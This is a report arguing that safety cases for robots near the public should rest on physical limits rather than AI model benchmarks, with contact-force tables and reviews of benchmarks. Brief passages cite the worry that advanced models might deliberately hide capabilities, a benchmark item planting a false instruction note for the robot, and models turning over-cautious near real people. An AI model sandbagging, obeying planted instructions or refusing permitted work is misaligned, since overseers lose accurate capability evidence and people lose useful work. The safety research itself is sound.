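# Safety cases for robots near bystanders, based on their physical limits

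## The robots, the people near them and what a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Robot makers now need them too, because robots have begun to work in shops, theme parks and stations, near people who are neither operating nor using them.

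One way to build a safety case is to start from the robot's body. Mass, speed and motor strength limit how badly a robot can injure someone, regardless of what its software commands, and an engineer can measure all three on a test rig. The more familiar way to judge a robot is by its AI model, which developers score on a model benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks or questions. How much of a safety case can rest on the body alone depends first on which robots and people the case covers.

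### Which robots, and how many

Humanoids get most of the attention. The *Humanoid Robot Survey* from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, requires a humanoid to have a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and either legs or wheels, so a robot on wheels can qualify. The survey sorts humanoids into two classes: those up to 140 cm tall, roughly the height of a ten-year-old child, and those taller.

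Other mobile robots raise the same physical questions. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes four-legged "robot dogs" that already patrol oil refineries. Wheeled robots with arms fetch and pack goods. At a robot conference covered in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), visitors scanned a code to place an order and watched one of these robots pick, pack and label the items. Most delivery robots are boxes on wheels without arms, but they share pavements and corridors with bystanders.

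Estimates of humanoid shipments differ widely. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, projects that makers will ship more than 50,000 in 2026, about three times the 2025 number. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for the same year from Yano Research, a Japanese firm. Counts for months already past also disagree, so optimism does not explain the gap. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 robots worldwide, while Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone and put China's share of the world total at 97%, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

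If the committee's pace held for a full year, the total would be about 82,000. This matches Yano's number, though perhaps by coincidence. Counterpoint's own tally, however, was just over 38,000 after nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Makers shipped about 16,000 in the third quarter, and would have to ship another 12,000 in the fourth to reach 50,000, or 44,000 to reach 82,000. Each forecast therefore fits only one of the two counts, most likely because the counters define a humanoid differently. Berg Insight's estimate of 16,000 for all of 2026, which I-Connect007 reported, looks too low on any count, because Smart Analytics Global found more than that in the first six months.

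Where the robots go matters more for safety than how many are shipped. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, performance, data collection and research still accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. The growth since then has come from shops, amusement parks and public transport. Infox.ru reports that the maker AGIBOT may have close to 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong parks by the end of the year. Use in factories and warehouses remains mostly experimental.

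Barriers are still normal on industrial sites. Future Markets, Inc.'s *The Global Humanoid Robots Market 2026-2036* lists "certified fenceless safety" among four hurdles the market has yet to clear, which implies that a humanoid on a production line usually works inside a fence or a marked-off cell. Makers intend humanoids to share space with people eventually, but Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) notes that standards bodies are still writing the safety standards for them. The draft standard for balancing robots excludes places open to the public. Robots in shops may or may not work near customers. The Chinese company Galbot told Xinhua that its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, but Counterpoint describes some pharmacies of this kind as unmanned, and a robot in a closed stockroom may never meet a customer. Shipment figures are broken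 down by application, so they don't show how many robots work within arm's reach of the public.

### Bystanders, workers and operators

A bystander is a person near the robot who has no training, no protective equipment and no part in its task. The term includes children and frail people. A trained worker shares the robot's workplace but knows where to stand and what the warning light means, and may wear safety shoes or a helmet. The operator starts the robot, sets its tasks and can stop it.

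The difference matters because much of industrial safety depends on the worker. An employer can instruct staff, keep them out of a robot's cell while it runs and discipline those who go in anyway. Workers also know that the job has risks and have at least some say in accepting them. A customer who walks into a pharmacy hasn't agreed to any risk from a robot there and may not notice it.

Bystanders can also be any age and size. A three-year-old is about 95 cm tall. The elbow of a 130 cm humanoid with human proportions is a little above 80 cm from the ground, level with that child's face, so a movement that would bump an adult's thigh could strike the child's head. Small children run, hide under things and hang on whatever sticks out. An old man with a walking frame cannot step back quickly enough.

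*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where one group discussed a robot that inspects railway lines. The group listed trespassers, who are bystanders present despite fences and signs, as an uncontrolled factor that human-operated systems often manage better.

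Some people fall between user and bystander. A visitor who scans a code and waits for her parcel has a small part in the robot's task, but she knows no more about its arm than the person behind her in the queue. Classing her as a user assumes knowledge she lacks, so it is more cautious to give her a bystander's protection.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In machinery safety, harm means injury or damage to health, and a hazard is anything that could cause it, such as a swinging arm, a hot battery or a gap between two links that can close on a finger. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

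An error rate is therefore not enough to determine risk. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. If every mistake is a dropped box of tissues, the risk to customers is close to nil. If, at the same error rate, one mistake in a hundred is a fast swing at head height in a busy aisle, the shop has a dangerous event every day.

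No robot is risk-free, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The road-vehicle industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, quote its standard, which defines a risk as unreasonable when it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Because this definition depends on context, a bruise that a warehouse might tolerate once a year among trained adults could be unacceptable in a toy shop, even with the same robot and the same force.

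### What goes into a safety case

A safety case has a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is that this robot is acceptably safe for this job in this place. The evidence consists of measurements, calculations, inspections and service records. The argument, which developers tend to neglect, is the reasoning for why that evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. Loba and colleagues complain that makers of automated vehicles often leave the argument implied in their published safety reports, and they hold that a collection of test results is no longer enough to release such a vehicle.

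They also distinguish risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument explains how each measure reduces a danger, while a confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument, for instance that the force sensor was accurate. Within the risk argument, some claims are based on features of the product and others on the process used to develop it. A safety case based on a robot's physical limits relies heavily on claims about the product, such as the maximum torque its motor can deliver. It still needs some evidence about the process, because a purchasing department could later substitute a stronger motor.

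According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the regulators at the British workshop also wanted a safety case to cover failure modes as well as normal operation, state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and include tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. Yan, Foster and colleagues list its six elements in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026). Goals are the claims to establish, strategies are ways of breaking a goal into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom of the diagram. Context specifies how to interpret a goal, assumptions are statements taken for granted, and justifications explain why a claim or step is acceptable.

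The table gives a small invented example, a two-armed wheeled robot that restocks pharmacy shelves. The contact limits are the greatest forces and pressures allowed on each part of the human body.

| Label | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The robot is acceptably safe to restock shelves while customers are in the shop | (top) |
| C1 | Context | One pharmacy, opening hours, customers of any age, no barrier | G1 |
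| C2 | Context | The robot's stated mass, top speed and heaviest load | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Take each identified hazard in turn | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The list of hazards is complete | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | A blow from an arm stays within the contact limits | S1 |
| J1 | Justification | The contact limits protect children and frail people | G2 |
| E1 | Evidence | Force measurements on a rig, with the arm at full speed and the heaviest load in hand | G2 |
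| G3 | Goal | The base cannot crush a customer against a shelf | S1 |
| E2 | Evidence | Pushing force of the base against a fixed plate, with the motors at full power | G3 |
| G4 | Goal | The robot does not tip over onto a customer | S1 |
| A2 | Assumption | The floor slopes by no more than two degrees | G4 |
| E3 | Evidence | Tilt test with both arms stretched out and loaded | G4 |

A reader who doubts a goal can check the items beneath it, and the layout makes gaps easier to find. Suppose a 20 kg child swings from the robot's outstretched arm. The tilt test used the heaviest parcel, which weighs far less than the child, so E3 no longer supports G4, and A1 is false if nobody listed climbing as a hazard. J1 would fail too if it relied on limits derived from healthy adult workers. The case can also fail when only the context changes. If the owner moves the robot to a railway station with ramps,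 every measurement remains correct, but C1 and A2 no longer hold, so G1 loses its support.

### The order of protective measures

Machinery designers reduce risk in a fixed order, set out in the international standard ISO 12100. First, they remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, for example with a lighter arm, a weaker motor, a rounded edge or a gap too wide to trap a finger. Next, they guard against the remaining danger with fences, covers, emergency stops or electronics that slow the robot when a person comes near. Last, they warn people through signs, beepers, manuals and training. The regulators at the British workshop asked for evidence of the hierarchy of control, a similar ranking from workplace safety that puts personal protective equipment last.

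The measures are ordered by how many things have to go right for each to work. A motor too weak to break a bone is still too weak if the camera fails. A fence works only while it is standing and its gate is shut, and a warning works only if the person sees it, understands it and obeys it.

The last step, warnings and training, is mostly unavailable for bystanders, because a toddler cannot read a sign and shoppers will not sit through a training course. The middle step, safeguards such as fences and stop buttons, is also less effective. A fence around a shop robot defeats the purpose of putting it on the shop floor, and a customer may not know where the stop button is. Switching off a robot is also harder when it needs active control to remain standing, according to Robotics & Automation News. Safety therefore depends much more on the design of the robot's body.

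Meeting that burden requires distinguishing physical limits from safety-rated limits. A physical limit is a bound on force, speed or energy that the robot's body sets, whatever the software commands, and it belongs to the first step. A safety-rated limit is a bound enforced by separate monitoring electronics, after engineers have assessed how often those electronics fail dangerously. It belongs with the guards.

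### Build and posture

A robot's "physical configuration" includes its build and its posture, which need different treatment in a safety argument. The build is the robot's mass, shape, base, drives and padding. After the robot leaves the factory, its build changes only through wear, repair or a new attachment. Posture is the position of the joints at a given moment, and it changes all the time. A 35 kg humanoid has the same build whether its arms are folded or one is stretched across an aisle, but with the arm stretched out it can hit a passer-by who would otherwise be out of reach, and it is easier to tip over.

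An engineer can weigh a robot once and rely on the result, but a claim about its posture has to hold for every position the joints allow, unless something keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones. A steel stop in the shoulder can do this as a built-in part of the robot. Monitoring electronics can do it too, but the engineer then has to show how rarely they fail. If the arms stay low only because the AI model usually keeps them there, the safety case depends on the model.

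## The argument from physical limits, and why model benchmarks cannot replace it

To leave the AI model out of a safety case, an engineer has to show that no command, however absurd, can make the robot injure someone. The argument for this has six premises.

1. For everyone who may be present, there are levels of contact that do not injure them.
2. The robot's build and posture keep every powered contact below those levels.
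3. Stopping, losing power and falling do not take the robot above them.
4. The limits still hold when the software fails, changes or comes under an attacker's control.
5. Other measures cover the remaining hazards.
6. Tests show that all of this is true of this robot in this place.

If all six hold, the risk to bystanders is tolerable whatever the model commands.

### How the premises fit together

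Premise 1 is a claim about people. A tap on the shoulder hurts nobody, so harmless levels exist, but the argument needs a number for each part of the body of the frailest person who may walk past. Premise 2 compares the robot with those numbers. Let F(u, q) be the force on a body part when the robot starts in posture q and the software sends the commands u, and let L be the contact limit for that part. The premise requires that

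max F(u, q) ≤ L,

where the maximum runs over every posture the joints allow and every command the software could send. One such command is full speed towards a child's face. Because the maximum already includes it, nobody has to estimate how often the model would send it, and the quality of the model drops out of the calculation.

Premise 3 is separate because motors don't cause every contact. A 35 kg humanoid that loses power may topple onto someone. Premise 4 rules out limits that are part of the same software as the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists software limits on speed and torque among the common protections, alongside hardware such as compliant materials and joints with a spring that absorbs shocks. Installing a new model leaves the spring in place, but it may remove a software limit unless that limit runs on separate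 safety-rated electronics that the model cannot alter.

Premise 5 covers all other hazards, including hot surfaces and whatever the robot is holding. It is much harder to establish than to write down. If the "other measures" include the model's own judgement, the case can no longer conclude that the risk is tolerable whatever the model commands. The case must then conclude separately that contact with the robot's body is tolerable under any command, and that the other hazards are tolerable as long as certain named measures work.

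Even a complete argument bounds only how severe a contact between the robot and a person can be, not how often contact happens. A shop would still have to decide how many harmless bumps its customers should put up with.

### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments developers could give for the safety of advanced AI systems into four kinds. Developers could argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it cannot cause one given measures such as monitoring (control), that it could cause one but will not (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers say it is safe (deference).

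The argument from physical limits is closest to the inability argument. For an AI model, a red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways the model could cause the catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it specifically to pass them, the team infers that it could not do the dangerous tasks either. For a robot, the engineer lists the ways it could strike or crush someone, drives its motors at full power against a force sensor and checks that the reading stays below the limit.

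It is easier to show that a motor can't exceed a given force than to show that a language model lacks a capability. Clymer and colleagues warn that a language model can do much better with careful prompting, and that more advanced systems might deliberately hide what they can do. A motor's peak torque doesn't depend on prompting, though the engineer must remove every software cap before measuring it, or the sensor will only record the cap. Clymer and colleagues also recommend measuring dangerous capabilities on a continuous scale, so that developers can show a margin of safety. Force is already measured on such a scale, so a robot whose hardest blow reaches half the limit has a safety margin of a factor of two.

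Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence but give them a weak rating for scalability, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects early safety cases to rely mainly on inability and later ones to rely on other arguments. Physical limits do not erode in this way, because a cleverer model does not make a motor stronger. They are more likely to erode because customers want stronger robots, and a humanoid that can lift a patient out of bed can also injure one. A cleverer model may also find more uses for a weak arm, such as opening a gate or turning on a stove, which makes premise 5 harder to satisfy.

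The comparison is also inexact because the inability is a property of the whole robot. The same model in a heavier machine could be dangerous, so a safety case for one body does not carry over to another. Where a safety-rated limit replaces a physical one, the argument becomes a control argument and depends on how reliably the safety-rated limit works.

### Musk's remark about Tesla's robot

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave an early public form of the argument in August 2021, when he announced a humanoid called the Tesla Bot. He said that Tesla would build it at a "mechanical level" so that a person could "run away from it, and most likely overpower it" (Smith, 2021). *Elon Musk unveils 'Tesla bot', a humanoid robot* (Kay, 2021) lists a planned height of 1.7 metres, a weight of 56 kg, a top speed of about 8 km/h and a dead lift of 68 kg. Musk said at the same event that the robot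 "probably won't work" at first (Fortune, 2021). A mechanical limit is appealing because it can protect people even if the software works badly.

However, the remark works as a safety criterion only for fit adults. A speed of 8 km/h is 2.2 metres per second, a gentle jog. A healthy adult can outrun that, but a toddler or an old man with a walking frame cannot. Lifting 68 kg takes a force of about 670 newtons, which no child could overpower. Running away also requires the person to see the robot coming. An accident in a shop is more likely to be a collision or a fall than the chase and struggle Musk described. Someone within reach of a swinging arm has a fraction of a second to react, and someone underneath a falling robot has little more.

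The 2021 figures were plans for a robot that Tesla had not yet built. A safety case would need the mass, speed and peak joint torques of the robot that Tesla delivers. There is also little published evidence about its software. Utomo (2026) found in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a comparison written for the software vendor eesel, that as of August 2026 Tesla had published no success rates by task for Optimus, as the robot is now called, and had never named the model that runs it.

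### The case for relying on the model

The alternative is a trustworthiness argument, in which developers test the model in a wide variety of situations, find that it behaves safely, and infer that it will continue to do so after deployment.

A robot that notices a child and stops is better than one that hits the child softly, so good judgement in the model is valuable. It could also prevent injuries that have nothing to do with the robot's own strength. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than half of preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home, mainly through falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A robot that understands what it sees might prevent some of these deaths, which padding on its arm cannot do. Good judgement would also allow people to use robots strong enough for heavy work,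 which a strict force limit would rule out.

Models also improve much faster than motors. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks, less than four months after its predecessor, ER 1.6. According to DeepMind's chart, which Utomo reproduces, the score for following safety instructions rose from 47.2% to 97.9% between the two models, and the score for detecting people within one metre rose from 51.1% to 93.0%. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

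### What the benchmarks measure

DeepMind has built a series of safety benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first one and also tested robot "constitutions", which are sets of written rules that a model derives from examples of undesirable situations.

Jindal and colleagues describe the second version. Its text part has 319 scenes, which a model wrote from real hospital injury reports. In one of them, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model under test must name the most likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help. In the video part, which has 287 generated clips, the model must identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The third part has 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit of the robot, such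 as a payload of 10 kg per arm, and the model must point only at objects that satisfy the limit. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenes on average. The top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the correct moment in 56% of clips, with an average error of up to 0.75 seconds. A robot walking at the Tesla Bot's planned top speed covers about 1.7 metres in that time. When the question concerned the robot's own body, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke the stated limit, depending on the model. If the robot's motor cannot lift more than 10 kg, that limit holds whatever the model answers.

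The newest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planning model as a supervisor. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when unsure. According to Utomo, DeepMind put the scores in a separate technical report.

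Several of the other robot-safety benchmarks published in 2026 measure safety separately from success. *SafeCasa* (2026) sorts every run into safe success, safe failure, unsafe success or unsafe failure, so a robot that delivers the cup but knocks a pan off the stove no longer gets full marks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests eight models that turn images and instructions directly into movement, and distinguishes reasoning errors from violations of physical constraints. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests whether three models can classify the safety of a scene and warn of an imminent collision. The best model score on either task was 56%, against 74% for a human expert on the same clips, measured by macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight.

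*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores, from a benchmark called RoboRisk with 92 tasks for a simulated robot arm and 13 for a real one. Some instructions are themselves harmful, such as putting a phone in water. In other tasks, a laptop lies in the path of a full cup, a cat jumps into the laundry basket halfway through, a note on the table contains a false instruction, or the robot has to remember a food allergy from an earlier round. A run counts as harmful if it causes damage or injury, or creates a clear danger of either, such as by moving a knife over someone's hand.

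The researchers also tested a safeguard called LEASH, in which a second, faster model must approve the task, each action and certain irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper. The table shows how often runs were harmful with and without LEASH.

| Model controlling the arm | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
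| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The zero-harm results are the best evidence so far for the rival argument, but the samples are small. With no harm in 13 runs, the true rate of harm could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. For GPT-6 Astra's 276 simulated runs, the upper limit is about 1%. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but the researchers ran each of the 92 tasks three times.

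### From a test score to a day's work

A 1% failure rate matters because robots make so many movements. At the 10,000 movements a day that Rachman and colleagues assume, a robot with a 99% success rate makes 100 errors a day. If one error in a hundred is dangerous, that means one dangerous error a day. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would be a considerable achievement, but it would still leave one dangerous error every ten days. Reducing that to one every ten years would require a success rate of about 99.9997%, which a benchmark with a few hundred tasks cannot distinguish from 99.9%.

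The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly, which is probably false. A model that fails to recognise a crawling child as a person will fail in the same way on every robot that runs it. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs like this, which are too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to occur in service. An average score can completely hide such a failure. A physical limit leaves the number of errors in the calculation unchanged but reduces the share that is dangerous, for example by making an arm too weak to injure anyone even if it swings wildly.

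Benchmark scores also stop applying when the model is retired. Utomo notes that DeepMind released ER 1.6 in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 31 August, so a safety case built on that model's scores would have lasted less than five months. Scores also depend on what carries out the model's instructions. ER 2 completed 60.0% of its tasks when it directed a real robot's control model, 42.9% with a simulated one, and 74.0% when a human carried out its instructions by remote control.

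A model's behavior can also change with its surroundings. Zhu and colleagues found that models which readily worked around people in simulation became much more cautious near real ones. On the real arm, none of the four best models managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to hand over a small knife. This change made the robot safer but less useful. The simulation had not predicted it, however, and another unpredicted change could make a robot less safe. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because it does not determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Physical limits can also stop holding if someone fits a stronger motor or a heavier gripper, but such a change is easier to notice than a new version of a model on a distant server.

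Google DeepMind does not offer its models as safety systems. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), its document on that model's uses and limits, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The company designed the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 to stop work when people enter the robot's area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Jindal and colleagues treat the reliability standards for industrial safety functions as a goal that AI systems can reach once the gaps in their results have closed.

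### Hazards of meaning

Defenders of the model can fairly reply that force limits do not prevent every injury. A robot can pour an acidic descaler into a bucket of bleach without exceeding any force limit, and the chlorine gas this releases can injure everyone in the room. Zhu and colleagues make the same point with a robot arm that follows a collision-free path and lowers an electronic device into water. The danger in both cases comes from what the objects are, which a force sensor cannot detect. In a home or a busy shop, nobody can list every dangerous combination beforehand, so the model will often have to recognise the danger.

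Good judgement, and tests of it, are therefore necessary for premise 5, but they do not support premises 2 to 4. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 to unstable motion rather than bad decisions. Both models struck the tabletop with the real arm, and Grok 4.7 also hit a camera. GPT-6 Luna collided with people in simulation. The researchers left it out of the physical trials to protect the robot and its operators, after seeing how erratically it moved the real arm. A limit on the arm's force would have helped anyone standing in its way, whereas knowledge about chemicals would not.

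Limiting the arm's strength does not stop it from mixing the bleach and the descaler, so a pharmacy that uses the robot must either accept the model's error rate or keep one of the two bottles out of the robot's reach.

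## How much contact a bystander's body can take

Most robot engineers start from ISO/TS 15066 to get the numbers that the first premise needs. This 2016 specification covers industrial robots that work beside trained staff without a fence. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO carried the specification's limits over unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots.

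The limits apply to a mode of operation called power and force limiting. A robot in this mode may touch people, provided that every contact stays below both a set force and a set pressure. Force is the total push, measured in newtons (N); 10 N is roughly the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. Pressure is the force per unit area where the push is most concentrated, measured in newtons per square centimetre.

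The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away. A clamping contact traps it, so the load continues, while in a transient contact the robot strikes the body part, which recoils within half a second. People tolerate short loads better, so the specification doubles most limits for transient contact. The values below come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), whose research supplied most of them.

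| Body region | Force, clamping | Force, transient | Pressure, clamping | Pressure, transient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 240–340 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 380–600 N/cm² |

The limits for the skull and face do not double for a brief blow, and they do not make it acceptable for a robot to hit someone on the head. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that head contact is ruled out, even under foreseeable misuse, and to measure any contact they cannot rule out. The neck's force limit of 150 N doubles for a brief blow, but the robot must never touch the larynx or the eyes.

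In a factory, designers can follow this rule by shifting the arm's large movements downwards, away from the operator's head, as the guide suggests. The same change in a shop would bring the arm level with a three-year-old's face.

### How researchers measured pain

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 29 points on each of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers. They used an algometer, which presses on the skin and records the load. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the procedure. Cushions held the subject still while a square plunger, 14 mm wide with rounded edges, pressed with a force that rose by 2 to 5 N per second. The subject pushed a button when the pressure became painful.

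Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the jaw muscle, the median subject felt pain at 15 N, the most sensitive tenth at 9 N or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 N or more. The peak pressure at the pain threshold there had a median of 66 N/cm², with a tenth of subjects at 34 N/cm² or less and a tenth at 182 N/cm² or more. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other subjects, while age made little difference.

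The standard-setters chose the third quartile as the pressure limit, which means three-quarters of the measured pain thresholds fall below it. About three in four of these healthy adults would therefore already feel some pain at the limit, so an engineer would be wrong to tell a shop owner that a robot within the limits cannot hurt anyone.

The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 publications and chose forces below those that cause even slight injuries. The doubling for brief blows also came from the literature. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) points out that nobody had checked these limits on human subjects. The same was true of the springs that measuring devices use to imitate the body. Researchers have since struck and pinched more than 100 volunteers to obtain measured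 values, and DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says the standards committees will take these into account in the next revision.

### Pain, minor injury and serious injury

A load at the pain threshold causes pain that fades when the load stops. Minor injuries, such as bruises, swelling and shallow cuts, heal by themselves. Serious injuries include skull fractures and damage to internal organs. Crash researchers grade severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), where level 1 is minor, level 2 moderate and level 3 serious.

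Zanella and colleagues defend pain as the criterion because it normally starts before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. The Mainz experiment supports this for slow pressure on healthy people. Its 12,047 measurements produced 16 bruises, all minimal. However, every subject could stop the plunger at once, which nobody can do with a swinging robot arm.

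Data on serious injury come from crash dummies, accident reconstructions and cadavers. Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues note in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) that most of the cadavers were of older adults, so researchers have developed scaling laws to adjust the results for age. There is very little evidence on contact that is hard enough to exceed the pain threshold but not to break a bone, because dead tissue doesn't bruise and few volunteers will agree to be injured. Most accidents with a slow shop robot would probably fall in this range.

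### A palm, an edge and a pinched finger

Engineers can measure a contact by its force, pressure or energy, or by how much it accelerates the head. Each measure misses some injuries that another would detect.

A larger contact area lowers the pressure of a robot's push but does not change the force limit. Suppose a robot pushes its broad, padded palm against a man's chest with 280 N. Spread over 60 cm², the pressure averages less than 5 N/cm², far below any limit in the table. The push can still load the tissue underneath or knock him over, so the force must be limited too. Zanella and colleagues suggest that a robot with twice the contact area could safely move twice as fast, because they take the tabulated forces to be pressure limits applied to about one square centimetre. The force and pressure limits would then be roughly equal in number, but the table gives the face a pressure limit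 of 110 N/cm² and a force limit of 65 N.

If the palm hits his head instead, acceleration also matters. The usual measure is the head injury criterion (HIC). Researchers average the head's acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over an interval of up to 15 milliseconds. They raise the average to the power of 2.5, multiply by the length of the interval in seconds, and report the highest value that any interval gives. A slow shove has an HIC of almost zero, even if it bends the neck.

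Pressure matters most when the contact is a narrow edge. A metal sheet 1.5 mm thick that lies across 2 cm of finger touches 0.3 cm² of skin. A force of 140 N, which the force limit allows even in clamping, would produce an average pressure of about 470 N/cm², well above the clamping limit for any part of the hand. The peak pressure is higher than the average. In the Mainz experiment, the median pain threshold at the jaw corresponds to an average of 8 N/cm² under the plunger, but the median peak was 66 N/cm². Dividing force by area could therefore badly underestimate the peak pressure.

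Energy is a poor guide to pain and cuts, since a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. It is no guide at all to the harm from a pinched finger. A gripper with an effective mass of 1 kg that closes at 5 cm per second carries about a thousandth of a joule, which is harmless, but once it has trapped the finger, its motor can keep pressing with 200 N. The relevant measures are the sustained force, the pressure and the time until someone can free the finger. DGUV requires a way for a trapped person to get loose, such as a switch that releases the brakes, but a four-year-old would not know about the switch.

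The specification may also be too lenient about trapped body parts. According to Zanella and colleagues, it lowers the permitted force for clamping but still calculates the impact as if the body part could recoil. They recalculated the permitted speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, and found the largest differences for the neck, arms and hands. The permitted speed for hitting a hand averages 2.2 m/s if the hand is free, but only about 0.6 m/s if it might be trapped.

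### Edges and corners against the hand

The pain studies used a plunger with rounded edges, but a shop robot may be holding a tin lid or a circuit board. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, tested sharper shapes on pigs' feet, which are anatomically similar to human hands. They hung each specimen on a pendulum representing the person's hand and arm, and struck it with a second pendulum representing the robot. The robot pendulum had an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg, moved at 0.25 to 2 m/s and carried an aluminium wedge, a pointed corner or a thin sheet.

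Of 714 valid impacts, 333 cut the skin and 19 reached tendon or bone. Cuts were much less common at low speeds. In impacts of up to 1 m/s, the pointed corner cut the skin in 25% of cases with the lighter arm and 32% with the heavier one. Up to 0.5 m/s, the only cuts came from the corner with the heavier arm, in 17% of cases. In earlier tests by the same group, in which the specimen could not move away, impacts at just 0.25 m/s easily cut the skin.

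These results show why a force limit is not enough for a robot that carries things. The corner left marks in the skin at an average of 105 N, well under the 280 N that the specification allows for a brief blow to the hand. The researchers could not tell whether such marks would have become bruises in a living person. Pig skin can also be thicker than the skin on the back of a human hand, and no specimen represented a child's finger.

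### The objection about who was measured

The limits describe healthy adults at work, but bystanders can be anyone. DGUV says that the Mainz results do not readily transfer to sick people, and its guide does not cover household or service robots. The guide also calls for the employer to choose qualified operators and to keep third persons out of the robot's area, or at least supervise them. A shop cannot choose which customers come near its robot, and it cannot keep them all away or supervised.

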